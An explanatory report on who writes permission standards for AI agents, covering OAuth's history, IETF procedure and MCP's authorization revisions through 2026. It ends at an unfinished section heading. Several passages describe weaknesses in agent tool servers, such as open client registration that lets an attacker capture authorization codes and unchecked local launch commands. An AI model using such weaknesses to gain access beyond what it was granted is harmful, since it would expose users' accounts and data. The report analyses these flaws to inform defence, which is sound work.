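# Who Writes the Permission Standards for Autonomous AI Agents

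## What a permission standard is and who can write one

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A permission standard is a shared specification for granting, expressing, checking, passing on or withdrawing an agent's authority to act. It has to be shared because an agent works across services run by different companies, such as an airline, a bank and a calendar provider, which can honour the same permission only if they agree on how to write and check it. Internet engineers, industry consortia, government agencies, payment networks and AI companies are all writing such standards, and none of them has the authority to decide for the others.

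Suppose someone tells an agent to book a three-day trip to Lisbon for less than 900 euros. The agent reads the person's calendar, compares flights, pays for a ticket, and perhaps hands the hotel search to a second agent that a travel company runs. At each stop a server has to decide whether to cooperate, and the same questions keep coming up:

- Who is asking? The airline's server sees only a message from a program, and anyone can write a program.
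- For whom? The calendar and the money belong to one particular person, while the agent may serve thousands.
- To do what? Reading a calendar is a smaller thing than deleting meetings from it, and buying one ticket is smaller than having free use of the card.
- For how long? The booking takes an afternoon. A permission that still works a year later is a liability.
- May the agent pass the job on? If so, the hotel agent presumably needs the dates and not the whole calendar.

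### The vocabulary of permission

Authentication means establishing who or what is making a request. Authorization means deciding whether that party may do what it asks. A server can correctly identify an agent and still wrongly let it delete meetings. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation (a consortium that publishes standards for online identity), splits authentication into two parts when an agent acts for a person. The service has to confirm the identity of the agent software. It also has to confirm who the person is and that they meant to give the agent these particular powers.

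This handing over of authority, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another, is called delegation. The usual shortcut is impersonation, where the agent uses the person's own login and the server cannot distinguish between them. South reports that agents often work this way, so nobody can tell from the logs whether the traveller or the agent bought the ticket. With real delegation, the credential identifies both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it. When that agent delegates to another, engineers want the authority it passes on to be no greater than its own, a rule called attenuation.

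A scope is a label for the kinds of action a program may take, such as reading a calendar. An access token is a string of characters that the program presents as a credential to show what it may do. Both terms come from OAuth, a framework that lets a user give one program access to another service without handing over a password. OAuth is the work of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's core protocols. Nearly every proposal for agent permissions is either based on OAuth or critical of it.

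### One OAuth grant, step by step

Before OAuth, people normally let a program use another service by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program has to store the password, and it gets access to everything the password opens, with no time limit. The account owner cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too.

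OAuth replaces the password with a token that covers less and runs out. Four parties take part. In the trip example the traveller owns the calendar, and the agent is the program that wants to read it (the "client", in OAuth's terms). The calendar company runs an authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the calendar itself. Ahead of time, the agent's developer registers the program with the authorization server, typically through a web form, and receives an identifier for it. The grant then goes like this:

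1. Request. The agent sends the traveller's browser to the authorization server, along with its identifier, the scope it wants and an address to return to.
2. Consent screen. The authorization server has the traveller log in and asks whether to allow the access. The agent never sees the password.
3. Code. If the traveller agrees, the server sends the browser back to the agent with a short-lived authorization code. Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most and forbids using a code twice.
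4. Token. The agent sends the code straight to the authorization server, proves its own identity if it holds credentials for doing so, and receives an access token. The detour keeps the token itself out of the browser, where other software might see it.
5. Call. The agent presents the token with each request, and the resource server checks it and returns the calendar entries that the scope covers.
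6. Expiry. The token stops working, after an hour in Hardt's example. The agent may hold a refresh token, a second credential that it can trade for a new access token of the same or narrower scope. Otherwise it has to start again at step 1.

OAuth doesn't define any scope values. Each authorization server makes up its own labels or borrows them from an extension, so a label that means "read only" at one company may mean nothing at another. A "payments" label also doesn't specify a limit such as "one return flight, under 900 euros".

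The timing of the check matters too. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a revision that is still in progress, explain that the authorization server evaluates its policies only when it creates a token. After that, the resource server just has to confirm that the token is valid. For a photo-printing service this is a sensible economy. For an agent it means that a permission settled at nine o'clock can still stand at ten to ten, whatever the agent has read or decided to do in between. (The same authors stress that OAuth is "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". Services that want to know who the user is add OpenID Connect, which builds on it.)

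All of this fits a fixed program. Registration ties the identifier to a known piece of software, and the person at the consent screen can guess what a printing service will do with photos. They can guess much less from an agent's name. South points out that a button click in an ordinary app is a clear and checkable sign of what the user wanted, whereas an agent may receive a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice and has to work out for itself what it has permission to do. An agent may also run into a service that its developer had never heard of, but the 2012 framework, on its own, needs someone to configure each client by hand for each authorization server.

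The flow also suits a user who is present, since steps 1 to 3 pass through that user's browser. OAuth does not require the user to be there, however. Hardt lets the authorization server establish approval "via other means", and a separate type of grant covers programs that act on their own behalf with no user at all. Refresh tokens keep access going after the user has left, but they cannot widen it. If the Lisbon agent finds at two in the morning that it also needs access to a loyalty account, someone has to be awake to approve it. Asking for fresh or stronger approval in this way is called step-up authorization. South expects users to face thousands of such requests and to start approving them by reflex.

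South concludes that OAuth works well when the agent stays inside one organisation's systems and the user is present. It may fall short when the agent crosses between organisations, works unattended, serves several people at once or spawns other agents. The OpenID Foundation writes identity standards, and WorkOS, which contributed South's time, sells login software, so neither had much reason to conclude that the existing standards were enough. Still, the gaps follow from how the OAuth flow works, and readers can check them against the six steps above.

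### Four kinds of author

Whoever fills those gaps will set rules for a great many agents, and the organisations that write such standards draw on quite different sources of authority. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) uses an existing taxonomy that separates formal standards organisations, consortia and single companies promoting their own standard. Government agencies that publish guidance are a fourth kind.

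Formal bodies include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They work through national delegations or member governments, and their standards carry weight because they are officially recognized, which makes them easy to cite in a law or a public tender. But official recognition doesn't guarantee that a standard will be used. In the 1980s, ISO and the ITU's predecessor wrote a complete set of networking standards, known as OSI. The European Community, IBM and DEC backed it, but it lost to TCP/IP, the simpler protocols that research networks already ran. Bucknall and colleagues recount that by the early 1990s, many of the committees drafting OSI were using email that ran on TCP/IP to do it.

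Open technical bodies and consortia have no government recognition. Their specifications have force because people implement them, and each new implementer gives the next one more reason to follow. Bucknall and colleagues put the IETF in this group together with the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund that companies set up within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. The two differ greatly in who participates. People take part in the IETF as individuals, since it has no members, though some employers pay people to participate full-time. The AAIF's members are companies, and their fees determine their say on its board.

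Guidance from a government agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) usually does not bind private companies directly. It gains force when a regulation, contract or purchasing rule refers to it. NIST's first steps on agents included a concept paper on agent identity and authorization and a request for comments on agent security.

A single company can also write a standard. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI, a direct competitor, was supporting it by March 2025. About fifteen months after MCP's release, one researcher identified more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the internet, which took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. A de facto standard is a specification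 that people follow because it is widely used, without formal approval or legal force. Bucknall and colleagues write that whoever can edit one holds "significant power over the ecosystem without any formalised authority".

Control of a specification can pass from one group to another. Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF thirteen months after releasing it. Similarly, OAuth's first version came from what Hardt describes as a small ad hoc community effort, and the IETF's standards-track version came later. The kind of author named on the title page is therefore a poor guide to where a rule started, and the early decisions may have been made by people working outside any standards process.

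### How a text becomes an IETF standard

At the IETF, which develops OAuth, the process begins with an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may post. If a topic seems to need its own group, supporters can request a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where participants discuss the topic and may test whether to charter a working group. The IETF advises supporters to approach an area director first. Area directors sit on the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which evaluates the requests. A topic can have at most two BoFs, according to the IETF's *BoF Coordination Meetings* page, and a working group can start without one.

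A working group has a charter to produce particular documents, and it may adopt a draft as the basis for one of them. It decides by rough consensus rather than by vote. The chairs judge whether participants broadly agree, sometimes by asking them to hum, and must make sure the group has dealt with objections.

Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed rewrite of the IETF's rules, a working group recommends its document to an area director. The IESG then announces a Last Call of at least two weeks, during which anyone may comment, and decides whether to approve the document. An approved document is published as an RFC, part of the numbered series that the IETF uses for its standards. Some RFCs are informational or experimental and are not standards. The first level of standard, Proposed Standard, usually requires no working implementation, although the IETF's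 motto is "rough consensus and running code". The highest level, Internet Standard, requires at least two independent implementations that work together, wide deployment, and at least six months at the level below. Even Internet Standards rely on "voluntary adherence", in the words of *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), the rulebook that the rewrite would replace.

An Internet-Draft is not a standard, but press accounts and online discussions often confuse the two, partly because the format can make a draft look official. In April 2026, *Internet Protocol Version 8 (IPv8)* (Thain, 2026) proposed a new version of the protocol that addresses internet traffic. Its header names an IETF working group and gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but an author can type those lines unaided, and the IETF's database lists the text as an individual submission. A thread about it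 on the forum Tildes was titled *IETF has published an IPv8 draft* until a commenter observed that this was about as meaningful as announcing that Wikipedia has published an article. The IETF puts a notice on the page of every such submission saying that the draft is "not endorsed by the IETF and has no formal standing". The same notice appears on the page for *ipv7* (xkul, 2025), which lapsed after six months.

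A draft adopted by a working group is more likely to become a standard, but it isn't one yet. The file name usually shows whether a draft has been adopted. OAuth 2.1 began as draft-parecki-oauth-v2-1, named after one of its authors, and became draft-ietf-oauth-v2-1 when the OAuth working group adopted it. In September 2026 it reached version 16 and was still a draft, with a December target for sending it to the IESG. Yet MCP's developers had already chosen OAuth 2.1 as their framework by the time South's paper appeared in October 2025. Under Bradner's rules, vendors should not claim compliance with an Internet-Draft. In practice a draft can still shape thousands of products, but its influence then comes from the companies that build on it rather than from IETF approval.

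The field is crowded. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight organisations with AI standards work under way, warns that the list is incomplete, and finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the web-standards body W3C than one might expect. For agents' permissions in particular, these are the main authors:

| Body | Type | Main output on agent permissions |
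|---|---|---|
| IETF | Open technical body | RFCs, including OAuth 2.0; drafts on agent identity and delegation |
| OpenID Foundation | Consortium | OpenID Connect; papers and profiles on identity for agents |
| OWASP (Open Worldwide Application Security Project) | Open community of security practitioners | Lists of agent risks and checklists for dealing with them |
| AAIF | Industry consortium | Home of MCP and of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents |
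| NIST and its counterparts abroad | Government agencies | Guidance and requests for comment |
| ISO and ITU | Formal standards bodies | General AI standards from ISO; early work on agents at the ITU |
| Payment networks | Companies setting their own terms | Rules for purchases by agents, including mandates (signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy) |
| Vendors such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Okta | Single companies | The original MCP (Anthropic) and A2A (Google); commercial systems for managing agents' identities |

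## Before agents: when internet standards did and did not bind, 1996 to 2024

Following an internet standard is voluntary, yet some standards have become hard limits on what people and programs can do online, while others changed almost nothing. OAuth 2.0, the privacy signal Do Not Track and HTTPS (the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol) are well-documented cases with very different outcomes.

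### Two arguments that standards govern people

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour alongside law, social norms and markets. He compared two university networks in the mid-1990s. At the University of Chicago, anyone could connect a machine to a wall socket and use the internet anonymously. Harvard's network accepted only machines that members of the university had registered, so administrators could trace what each machine did. Although the same laws applied on both campuses, the networks had different rules. Harvard's rule also enforced itself, because an unregistered machine could not connect, whereas someone can break a law and argue about it afterwards. Lessig worried that people would take such rules for facts of nature, when somebody had chosen them and could have chosen otherwise.

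In *Protocol Politics* (2009), a study of the internet addressing standard IPv6, internet governance scholar Laura DeNardis argues that the engineers who write protocols make public-interest decisions whether or not they mean to. An early way of forming IPv6 addresses put a device's hardware number into the address, which would have let observers follow a laptop from one network to the next. IETF participants noticed this and added a method that uses random numbers instead. Their decision affected the privacy of the protocol's users, and no legislature took part in it. DeNardis concludes that the public has a stake in who can join such discussions and whether outsiders can see how they went.

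Lessig's rule, though, worked because Harvard ran the network, whereas a standard is only a document and regulates nobody until someone builds it into a system that refuses people access. IPv6, published in 1998, still reaches only about half of internet users, according to Bucknall and colleagues. So for each standard, it matters who checks compliance and what happens to those who ignore it.

### OAuth 2.0: a loose standard that big platforms made strict

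An IETF working group developed OAuth 2.0 to succeed the community-written version 1.0, with Eran Hammer as lead author. The group's first draft, *OAuth 2.0* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010, the surname Hammer then used), credited engineers from Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft. In June 2012, after three years and more than two dozen drafts, Hammer resigned as lead author, withdrew his name from the document and left the group.

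Hammer (2012), in *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, blamed a conflict between "web" and "enterprise" interests. The web developers wanted something close to version 1.0 with a few repairs. The enterprise side, firms that make or use corporate identity systems, wanted a framework that would fit their existing products with few changes, and some hoped to make money by customizing it. At one early meeting, the web developers asked for a login flow suited to programs running in a browser, and the enterprise side asked for one based on SAML, a format for passing logins between corporate systems. By Hammer's account, the web developers drifted away after the first year, leaving a group that was "largely all enterprise… and me".

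His first technical complaint was about security. In OAuth 1.0, a program had to present its own credentials with the token on every request. Version 2.0 dropped this requirement and the cryptographic signatures, and relied on the encryption of the connection. The result is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, including a thief. His second complaint was that the group had not agreed on a required token type, a required grant type or any limit on extensions. "With very little effort, pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant," he wrote.

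The published standard supports his second point. Hardt, its only named editor, warned that the framework on its own would probably produce many implementations that could not work together. He expected later documents, called profiles, to narrow the options.

Others disputed Hammer's account. Tschofenig (2012), in *Re: Oauth blog post*, a message to the IETF's general mailing list, wrote that Hammer had left because the group rejected some of his design decisions, particularly one about security, and that this happens in other groups too. Tschofenig was one of the group's chairs, so he was also defending his own process. He answered the charge of enterprise dominance by pointing to the mix of small and large companies on the group's mailing list, but a list of subscribers doesn't show whose objections prevailed. IBM Community (2012) carried a reply from the enterprise side, which said that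 customers want something simple to use but also demand flexibility, and that OAuth 2.0 balances the two. Hammer could have accepted that description and still seen the balance as the problem.

Later events only partly fit either camp's account. Hammer predicted that OAuth 2.0 would spread for lack of alternatives, that major security failures would follow within a couple of years, and that the name would lose its value as new communities built replacements. OAuth 2.0 did spread, and no replacement displaced it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the IETF's revised security advice, calls it the standard for protecting APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. It also reports that attackers keep exploiting weaknesses that engineers already knew about. Earlier, Dark Reading's *The Road To Hell Is Authenticated By Facebook*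 reported that a researcher named Homakov had found a way to steal credentials through Facebook's OAuth login using a Chrome bug, and had borrowed Hammer's phrase "Road to Hell" to describe it.

OAuth 2 spread in large part because companies required it of programs that needed their data. Bray (2012), who worked at Google, wrote in *OAuth2 dead* that for a large and growing share of the company's APIs it was "OAuth 2 or nothing", so a developer who wanted to read a user's Gmail had to use it. The standard did much less to bind the platforms. Hammer noted that Facebook was still running a draft a year and a half old and had no reason to update, because a program written for Facebook's version was unlikely to work anywhere else anyway. James Roper, a reader commenting on Bray's post, argued that developers would have written software for Google even if it had invented its own protocol, while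 a start-up needs a standard that simply works.

Three years later, *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API* (Parecki, 2015) found that most implementations still did not interoperate, though they were similar enough that developers had few new concepts to learn. The IETF has been tightening the text ever since. Its 2025 advice bans the grant in which a user types a password into the requesting program. It also tells servers to tie tokens to the program that received them where they can, which restores some of the protection version 1.0 had. In December 2025, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025) began a further update to cover threats discovered since then. Hammer had wanted a ten-page profile, "a 2.1 that's really 1.5". The draft of OAuth 2.1 by Hardt and colleagues removes the features found to be insecure, but it is more than a hundred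 pages long.

### Do Not Track: a request that sites could ignore

Do Not Track was much simpler. When a user switched on a setting, the browser added a short line to every request, asking the site not to track them. LWN, a technology news site, dates support in Internet Explorer to March 2011, in Safari to April 2011 and in Chrome to November 2012. In September 2011 the web-standards body W3C formed a working group to define the signal and how sites should respond to it.

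The first task was easy, but the second meant asking advertising companies, which had seats in the group, to give up data they made money from. In July 2013 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry consortium, offered its own version. As Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013) describes it, companies would have faced limits on keeping the exact addresses of pages a user had visited, but could have continued recording presumed interests such as "interested in travel". A user who had asked not to be tracked would still have had a profile. The group declined to use the proposal as the base for its text, and its two co-chairs defended the decision in the W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum*. By then the group had worked for almost two years, held eight face-to-face meetings and exchanged thousands of emails.

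The DAA then walked out. In its letter, which AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group* printed in full, the DAA said the group could not produce a workable solution and that the DAA would convene its own forum. It lost little by leaving. The regime was to be voluntary, according to Next TV's *DAA Exits W3C Do Not Track Working Group*, and the DAA already ran its own opt-out scheme under rules it had written. In a poll of the working group, reported on the website of the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, 20 respondents said taking part was not in their interests, and 26, a majority, voted against going ahead on the leaders' latest terms. By this time all the major browsers offered the Do Not Track setting, but switching it on did not stop tracking.

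The group carried on until January 2019. Near the end, the W3C extended the group's charter so that it could try to fit the signal to European privacy law, which requires consent for some tracking. This might have given the signal legal force, but the attempt came too late. Jia (2019), announcing the closure for the W3C, gave the reason that "adoption has not proceeded".

Do Not Track would probably have failed even without the dispute over what "tracking" meant. The site that received the request decided whether to honour it, had a financial reason not to, and could keep a record of the visit that the browser could not see. With OAuth, the company that holds the data runs the check, and a program without a valid token gets nothing.

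### HTTPS waited almost two decades, and DNSSEC is still waiting

HTTPS met no comparable opposition. The IETF published HTTP/1.0 in 1996 without encryption, so anyone on the path between browser and site could read or alter a page. Netscape was already working on an encryption layer. The IETF took it over, renamed it TLS, published it in 1999 and described its use with HTTP in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues recount that HTTPS was then used mostly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry's rules required it. In 2017 half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

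The two usual measures of adoption, the share of page visits and the share of sites, give different results. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most of the pages people visited were encrypted by then, but only because a minority of sites, which draw much of the traffic, had switched.

Cost and effort were the main obstacles for the others. A site needed a certificate, which is a signed statement that it controls its domain name, and certificates cost money and were notoriously hard to install. The site's owner had to handle all of this, even though visitors faced most of the risk if the site had no certificate. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, likewise blames technical complexity and poor economic incentives for the delay.

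Three changes came close together. Let's Encrypt, whose first year Aertsen studied, began issuing free certificates and made them much easier to get. Browsers started warning users about unencrypted sites. And the US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. The order's effect is the easiest to see. *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), by 18F, a digital-services team inside the government, reported that support across the executive branch's .gov domains had grown from a clear minority to a clear majority, and that the government was now ahead of the private sector. 18F was part of the government it was assessing, though it published the data. For the rest of the web, nobody can neatly separate the effects of the three changes. They also reinforced one another. 18F advised agencies to close the remaining gaps by using free or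 inexpensive certificates and by "preloading" their domains, which means adding them to a list built into browsers of sites to contact only over HTTPS.

Cheap encryption then made a stricter OAuth possible. In 2012 Hardt recommended but did not require encryption for the step that returns the user's browser to the requesting program, because requiring it would have been "a significant hurdle for many client developers". In 2025 Lodderstedt and colleagues prohibited unencrypted responses at that step, except for apps that receive the response on the user's own device.

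DNSSEC shows what can happen without such a push. It adds signatures to the internet's directory of names, so that a computer looking up a bank's address can tell whether someone has forged the answer. The IETF published its current form in 2005, but according to Bucknall and colleagues, adoption was still in single digits in 2026. They partly blame a collective action problem. Signing a name achieves little while few computers check signatures, and there is little to check while few names are signed. In 2008 the White House budget office told federal agencies to sign their .gov names, but that order gave private companies no reason to follow, and browsers do not warn users when a name is unsigned.

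### What makes a standard bind

A gatekeeper can enforce a standard if it controls something the other party needs, such as visitors or, in Google's case, access to users' data. Browser makers backed both HTTPS and Do Not Track, but they had this leverage only with HTTPS. A shop may lose customers if a browser marks it as "not secure", while advertisers faced no penalty from the browser for ignoring the Do Not Track signal.

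Low cost also matters, and the cost includes lost income. A programmer could have written code to read the Do Not Track line in very little time, but obeying it would have cost the advertiser revenue. Low cost seems to help mainly by removing an excuse for not complying. Let's Encrypt was already issuing free certificates when half of the most popular sites still defaulted to plain HTTP, and many of those sites switched only after warnings and orders.

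Law, procurement rules and private contracts can replace a gatekeeper, but only for those they cover. Card-industry rules secured payments but for years did not affect the rest of the web. The federal order on HTTPS was effective on .gov domains, and the one on DNSSEC had no visible effect on private companies.

These are a few famous cases, and other standards may have spread for other reasons. But they suggest some caution about calling a standard "binding", for agents too, because a gatekeeper that enforces a standard enforces its own version. Developers in 2012 had to follow the draft that Facebook was running, regardless of what the IETF had agreed since.

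## Anthropic's Model Context Protocol acquires access rules, November 2024 to July 2026

MCP had no access rules when Anthropic released it in November 2024. Its developers have since added them in four revisions, mostly by borrowing from OAuth, as use of the protocol has grown. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, a fourfold increase that year.

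In MCP, the host is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. Inside the host, a client connects to a server, a program that offers a service's data and functions. Each function the model can call is a tool. In the Lisbon example, the assistant is the host, the calendar company runs a server, and "list events" and "delete event" would be two of the server's tools.

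The host starts local servers on the user's own computer and exchanges text with them through standard input and output (stdio). Other companies run remote servers, which the host reaches over the web. MCP's access rules apply only to remote servers.

### Consent without enforcement

Model Context Protocol's launch specification (2024) states, "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool," and adds that users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it. The consent rule isn't a formal requirement, because its "must" is in lower case. According to the 2026 draft of Model Context Protocol's overview, words such as "must" and "should" have their technical meaning only in capitals.

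The capitalised wording is weaker. Developers SHOULD build consent and authorization into their applications, since MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The tools page of the November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification adds that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, but it lets developers choose how users interact with tools. MCP follows the IETF's usage, in which SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons, so a host that lets an agent work overnight without asking anyone can still conform. A tool call does not show the server whether a person approved it.

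The launch version also had no rules about where a server should keep the credentials it needs for other services. According to Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), almost all the early sample servers relied on broad credentials that did not expire. The GitHub sample used a personal access token, a string that a user creates once and pastes into a program, and the database sample used a plain username and password. The official examples later improved, but by then thousands of developers had copied the pattern. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many tools ask for long-lived keys because the service behind them does not support OAuth, which left some developers little choice.

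### March and June 2025: MCP borrows OAuth

Remote servers needed to know which user a request came from and what that user had allowed, so the first item in the Model Context Protocol's March 2025 changelog is an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. It uses the usual OAuth flow with a safeguard called PKCE. A program on someone's laptop can't keep a permanent secret, so the client creates a temporary one for each login. It sends a scrambled version with the first request and the original when it exchanges the authorization code for an access token, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.

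Authorization remained "OPTIONAL" in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025). Remote servers that support it SHOULD follow the framework. Local servers SHOULD NOT, and should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, describe OAuth as mandatory from March 2025. At most, that is true of servers that have opted in to authorization, which the protocol's November 2025 rules still call OPTIONAL.

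The March design also gave tool developers a job that few of them wanted. The MCP server itself was responsible for handling logins and issuing tokens, so someone who only wanted to offer a calendar tool had to run a small identity service as well. The June revision moved this work to a separate authorization server, as Parecki (2025), one of the editors of OAuth 2.1, explained on the day it came out. The flow now starts with a refusal:

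1. The client calls the MCP server without a token, and the server turns it away.
2. The client reads a short file that the MCP server publishes, which lists the authorization servers it trusts.
3. The user logs in at one of these and approves the access.
4. The client returns to the MCP server with a token.

A company can thus put its existing login system in front of its MCP servers.

To protect against dishonest servers, Model Context Protocol's changelog of June 2025 also requires clients to name the server that each token is for. Otherwise, if the Lisbon agent sent a fraudulent hotel server a token that also worked at the calendar company, the hotel server could read the calendar. Servers must reject tokens issued for anyone else, and must not pass a client's token on to another service. The protection is complete only if the authorization server records the intended recipient in the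 token, but clients must send the name whether or not the authorization server supports this.

### November 2025: clients that nobody has registered

Registering OAuth clients in advance is impractical when thousands of clients may connect to tens of thousands of servers. MCP first addressed this with Dynamic Client Registration, an existing OAuth extension that lets a client register itself on first contact. The client sends its name and the address where the user's browser will later deliver the authorization code, and immediately receives an identifier. The June 2025 rules, as reproduced by Glama, still recommended that both sides support it.

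But anyone can fill in the form, so an attacker can register under the name of a well-known application and give their own return address. Each copy of a client may also need a separate registration. Auth0, which sells login software, compares this to making every visitor to an office building fill out a long form at the desk.

The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog recommends Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The developer publishes a small file on the web with the client's name and permitted return addresses, and the file's web address serves as the client's identifier. When a client requests authorization, the authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identifier in it matches the file's web address and that the requested return address is listed in the file. An attacker can still publish a file, but only at a web address the attacker controls.

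This ties a client to a web address but doesn't show whether its developer is honest. Desktop programs are especially vulnerable. The sample file in Model Context Protocol's guide to client registration lists return addresses on the user's own computer, where a different program could be listening. The authorization server also has to fetch an address supplied by a stranger, who might direct it to a private page inside the company's network.

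As with OAuth 2.1, MCP adopted the method before the IETF had finished it. The proposal to adopt it cited an individual Internet-Draft with Parecki's name in the file name. By November, the OAuth working group had adopted the draft, and the November rules cited version 00 of the group's draft.

Dynamic Client Registration remains as a fallback because some authorization servers don't support metadata documents, the newer method. A client should try a prearranged identifier first, then a metadata document, then dynamic registration, and ask the user to enter the information only if none of these is available. In July 2026 MCP's maintainers marked dynamic registration as deprecated, which means new software should avoid it and they plan to remove it. Their policy guarantees at least twelve months' notice.

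The November revision also spelled out step-up authorization. If the Lisbon agent has permission to read the calendar but tries to add a flight, the server can refuse and specify the scope the agent would need. The client then sends the traveller back to the consent screen and tries again with a new token. Clients are supposed to request only the scopes they need, but if the server doesn't indicate which those are, they should request every scope on its published list. The stated reason is that a general-purpose client usually lacks enough information about a service to choose. The breadth of a grant therefore depends heavily on whoever wrote the server's list.

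### What servers actually do

Skverer's survey for Astrix, a security company, produced two widely repeated figures from October 2025: 53% of MCP servers relied on static keys or tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The researchers downloaded the README files (introductory notes) of 5,205 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model classify them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the percentages are presumably based on some 3,600 servers. The model could not determine the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Along with the results, Astrix released a free tool for storing keys, and it sells a product that gives agents short-lived credentials.

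The low OAuth figure is also less damning than it looks, because the sample probably includes many local servers. One of the search terms was the name of the file where Claude's desktop application keeps its server settings. Skverer found that 79% of servers with API keys read them from environment variables, and under MCP's rules, local servers should get their credentials from the environment. A long-lived key on a laptop is still a risk, but in many of these cases the developer was following the specification.

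Two studies from 2026 tested running servers instead of reading their documentation. Zhou and colleagues found 28,715 candidates through two search engines that index internet-connected devices, sent each an opening MCP message, and confirmed 7,973 live remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an August audit of 414 internet-facing servers, of which 380 lacked OAuth. In a wider set of 640 servers, it counted 687 tools that would run operating-system commands for anyone who connected.

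| Study | What it examined | OAuth | Static keys or tokens | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files from 5,205 repositories | 8.5% | 53% | Not measured |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29.00% | 40.55% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 audited internet-facing servers | 8.2% | 91.8% together with the next column | See previous column |

These samples differ too much to show a trend in OAuth use, even though the reported share rose from 8.5% to 30% and then fell. A server without authentication also doesn't necessarily expose anything valuable. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let any visitor query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

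Using OAuth did not make a server safe, either. Zhou and colleagues also tested how well 119 servers had implemented it and found registration flaws in 115 of them (96.6%). They started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised Dynamic Client Registration, because they could not automate tests on the others. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The 96.6% figure therefore describes openly accessible servers with dynamic registration and can't be extended to MCP servers in general.

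Every server in that group had at least one flaw. All but five let anyone register any return address anonymously. An attacker can register an address, send the victim a link to the genuine login page, and receive the authorization code once the victim approves. On 72 servers the consent page did not show where the code would go, and 81 let a client skip PKCE or use a weak form of it. The researchers did not take over real accounts, but their reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

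Dynamic Client Registration was meant to offer open registration, so much of the 96.6% comes from the design and not from careless programming. Zhou and colleagues also blame the pace of change. MCP went from no authentication rules to a fairly complete OAuth framework in about a year, and many developers seem to have built only enough to make connections work. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same problem in the early internet, where secure versions of protocols had to compete with insecure ones already in use. MCP's developers added OAuth less than five months after launch, far sooner than the web got encryption, but a large installed base was still slow to adopt it.

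### Who has to guard a local launch

In April 2026 a dispute broke out over local servers, which the OAuth rules do not cover. The host starts a local server by running a command on the computer. Tom's Hardware explained that MCP's official software kits did not check this command, so outsiders could run their own programs on the machine if a product let them influence it.

In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security called this an architectural decision rather than an ordinary coding error and wanted Anthropic to fix it at the source. Its researchers had raised the matter several times since November 2025 and argued that one change to the protocol could have reduced the risk across many products, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they described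 more than 30 separate disclosures to affected projects and said they had run commands on six live services of companies with paying customers.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, prints the reply, in which Anthropic describes launching commands as "an explicit part" of how stdio operates. On that view, each product's developers must control who can set the command.

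Anthropic's position makes sense for a desktop application, whose user can run any program on the machine anyway. It is harder to defend for a web product that accepts server settings from strangers, especially when the official kits come without a check. flyingpenguin cites Flowise, a tool for building agents that was still vulnerable even though its developers filtered the commands. This supports OX's point that leaving filtering to each developer works poorly, though it also suggests that a filter in the official kits would have been hard to get right. OX's headline figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate, and the blog gives 7,374 as the number of public servers it confirmed. The July 2026 changelog lists no change to how hosts launch local servers.

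### July 2026: matching responses to their senders

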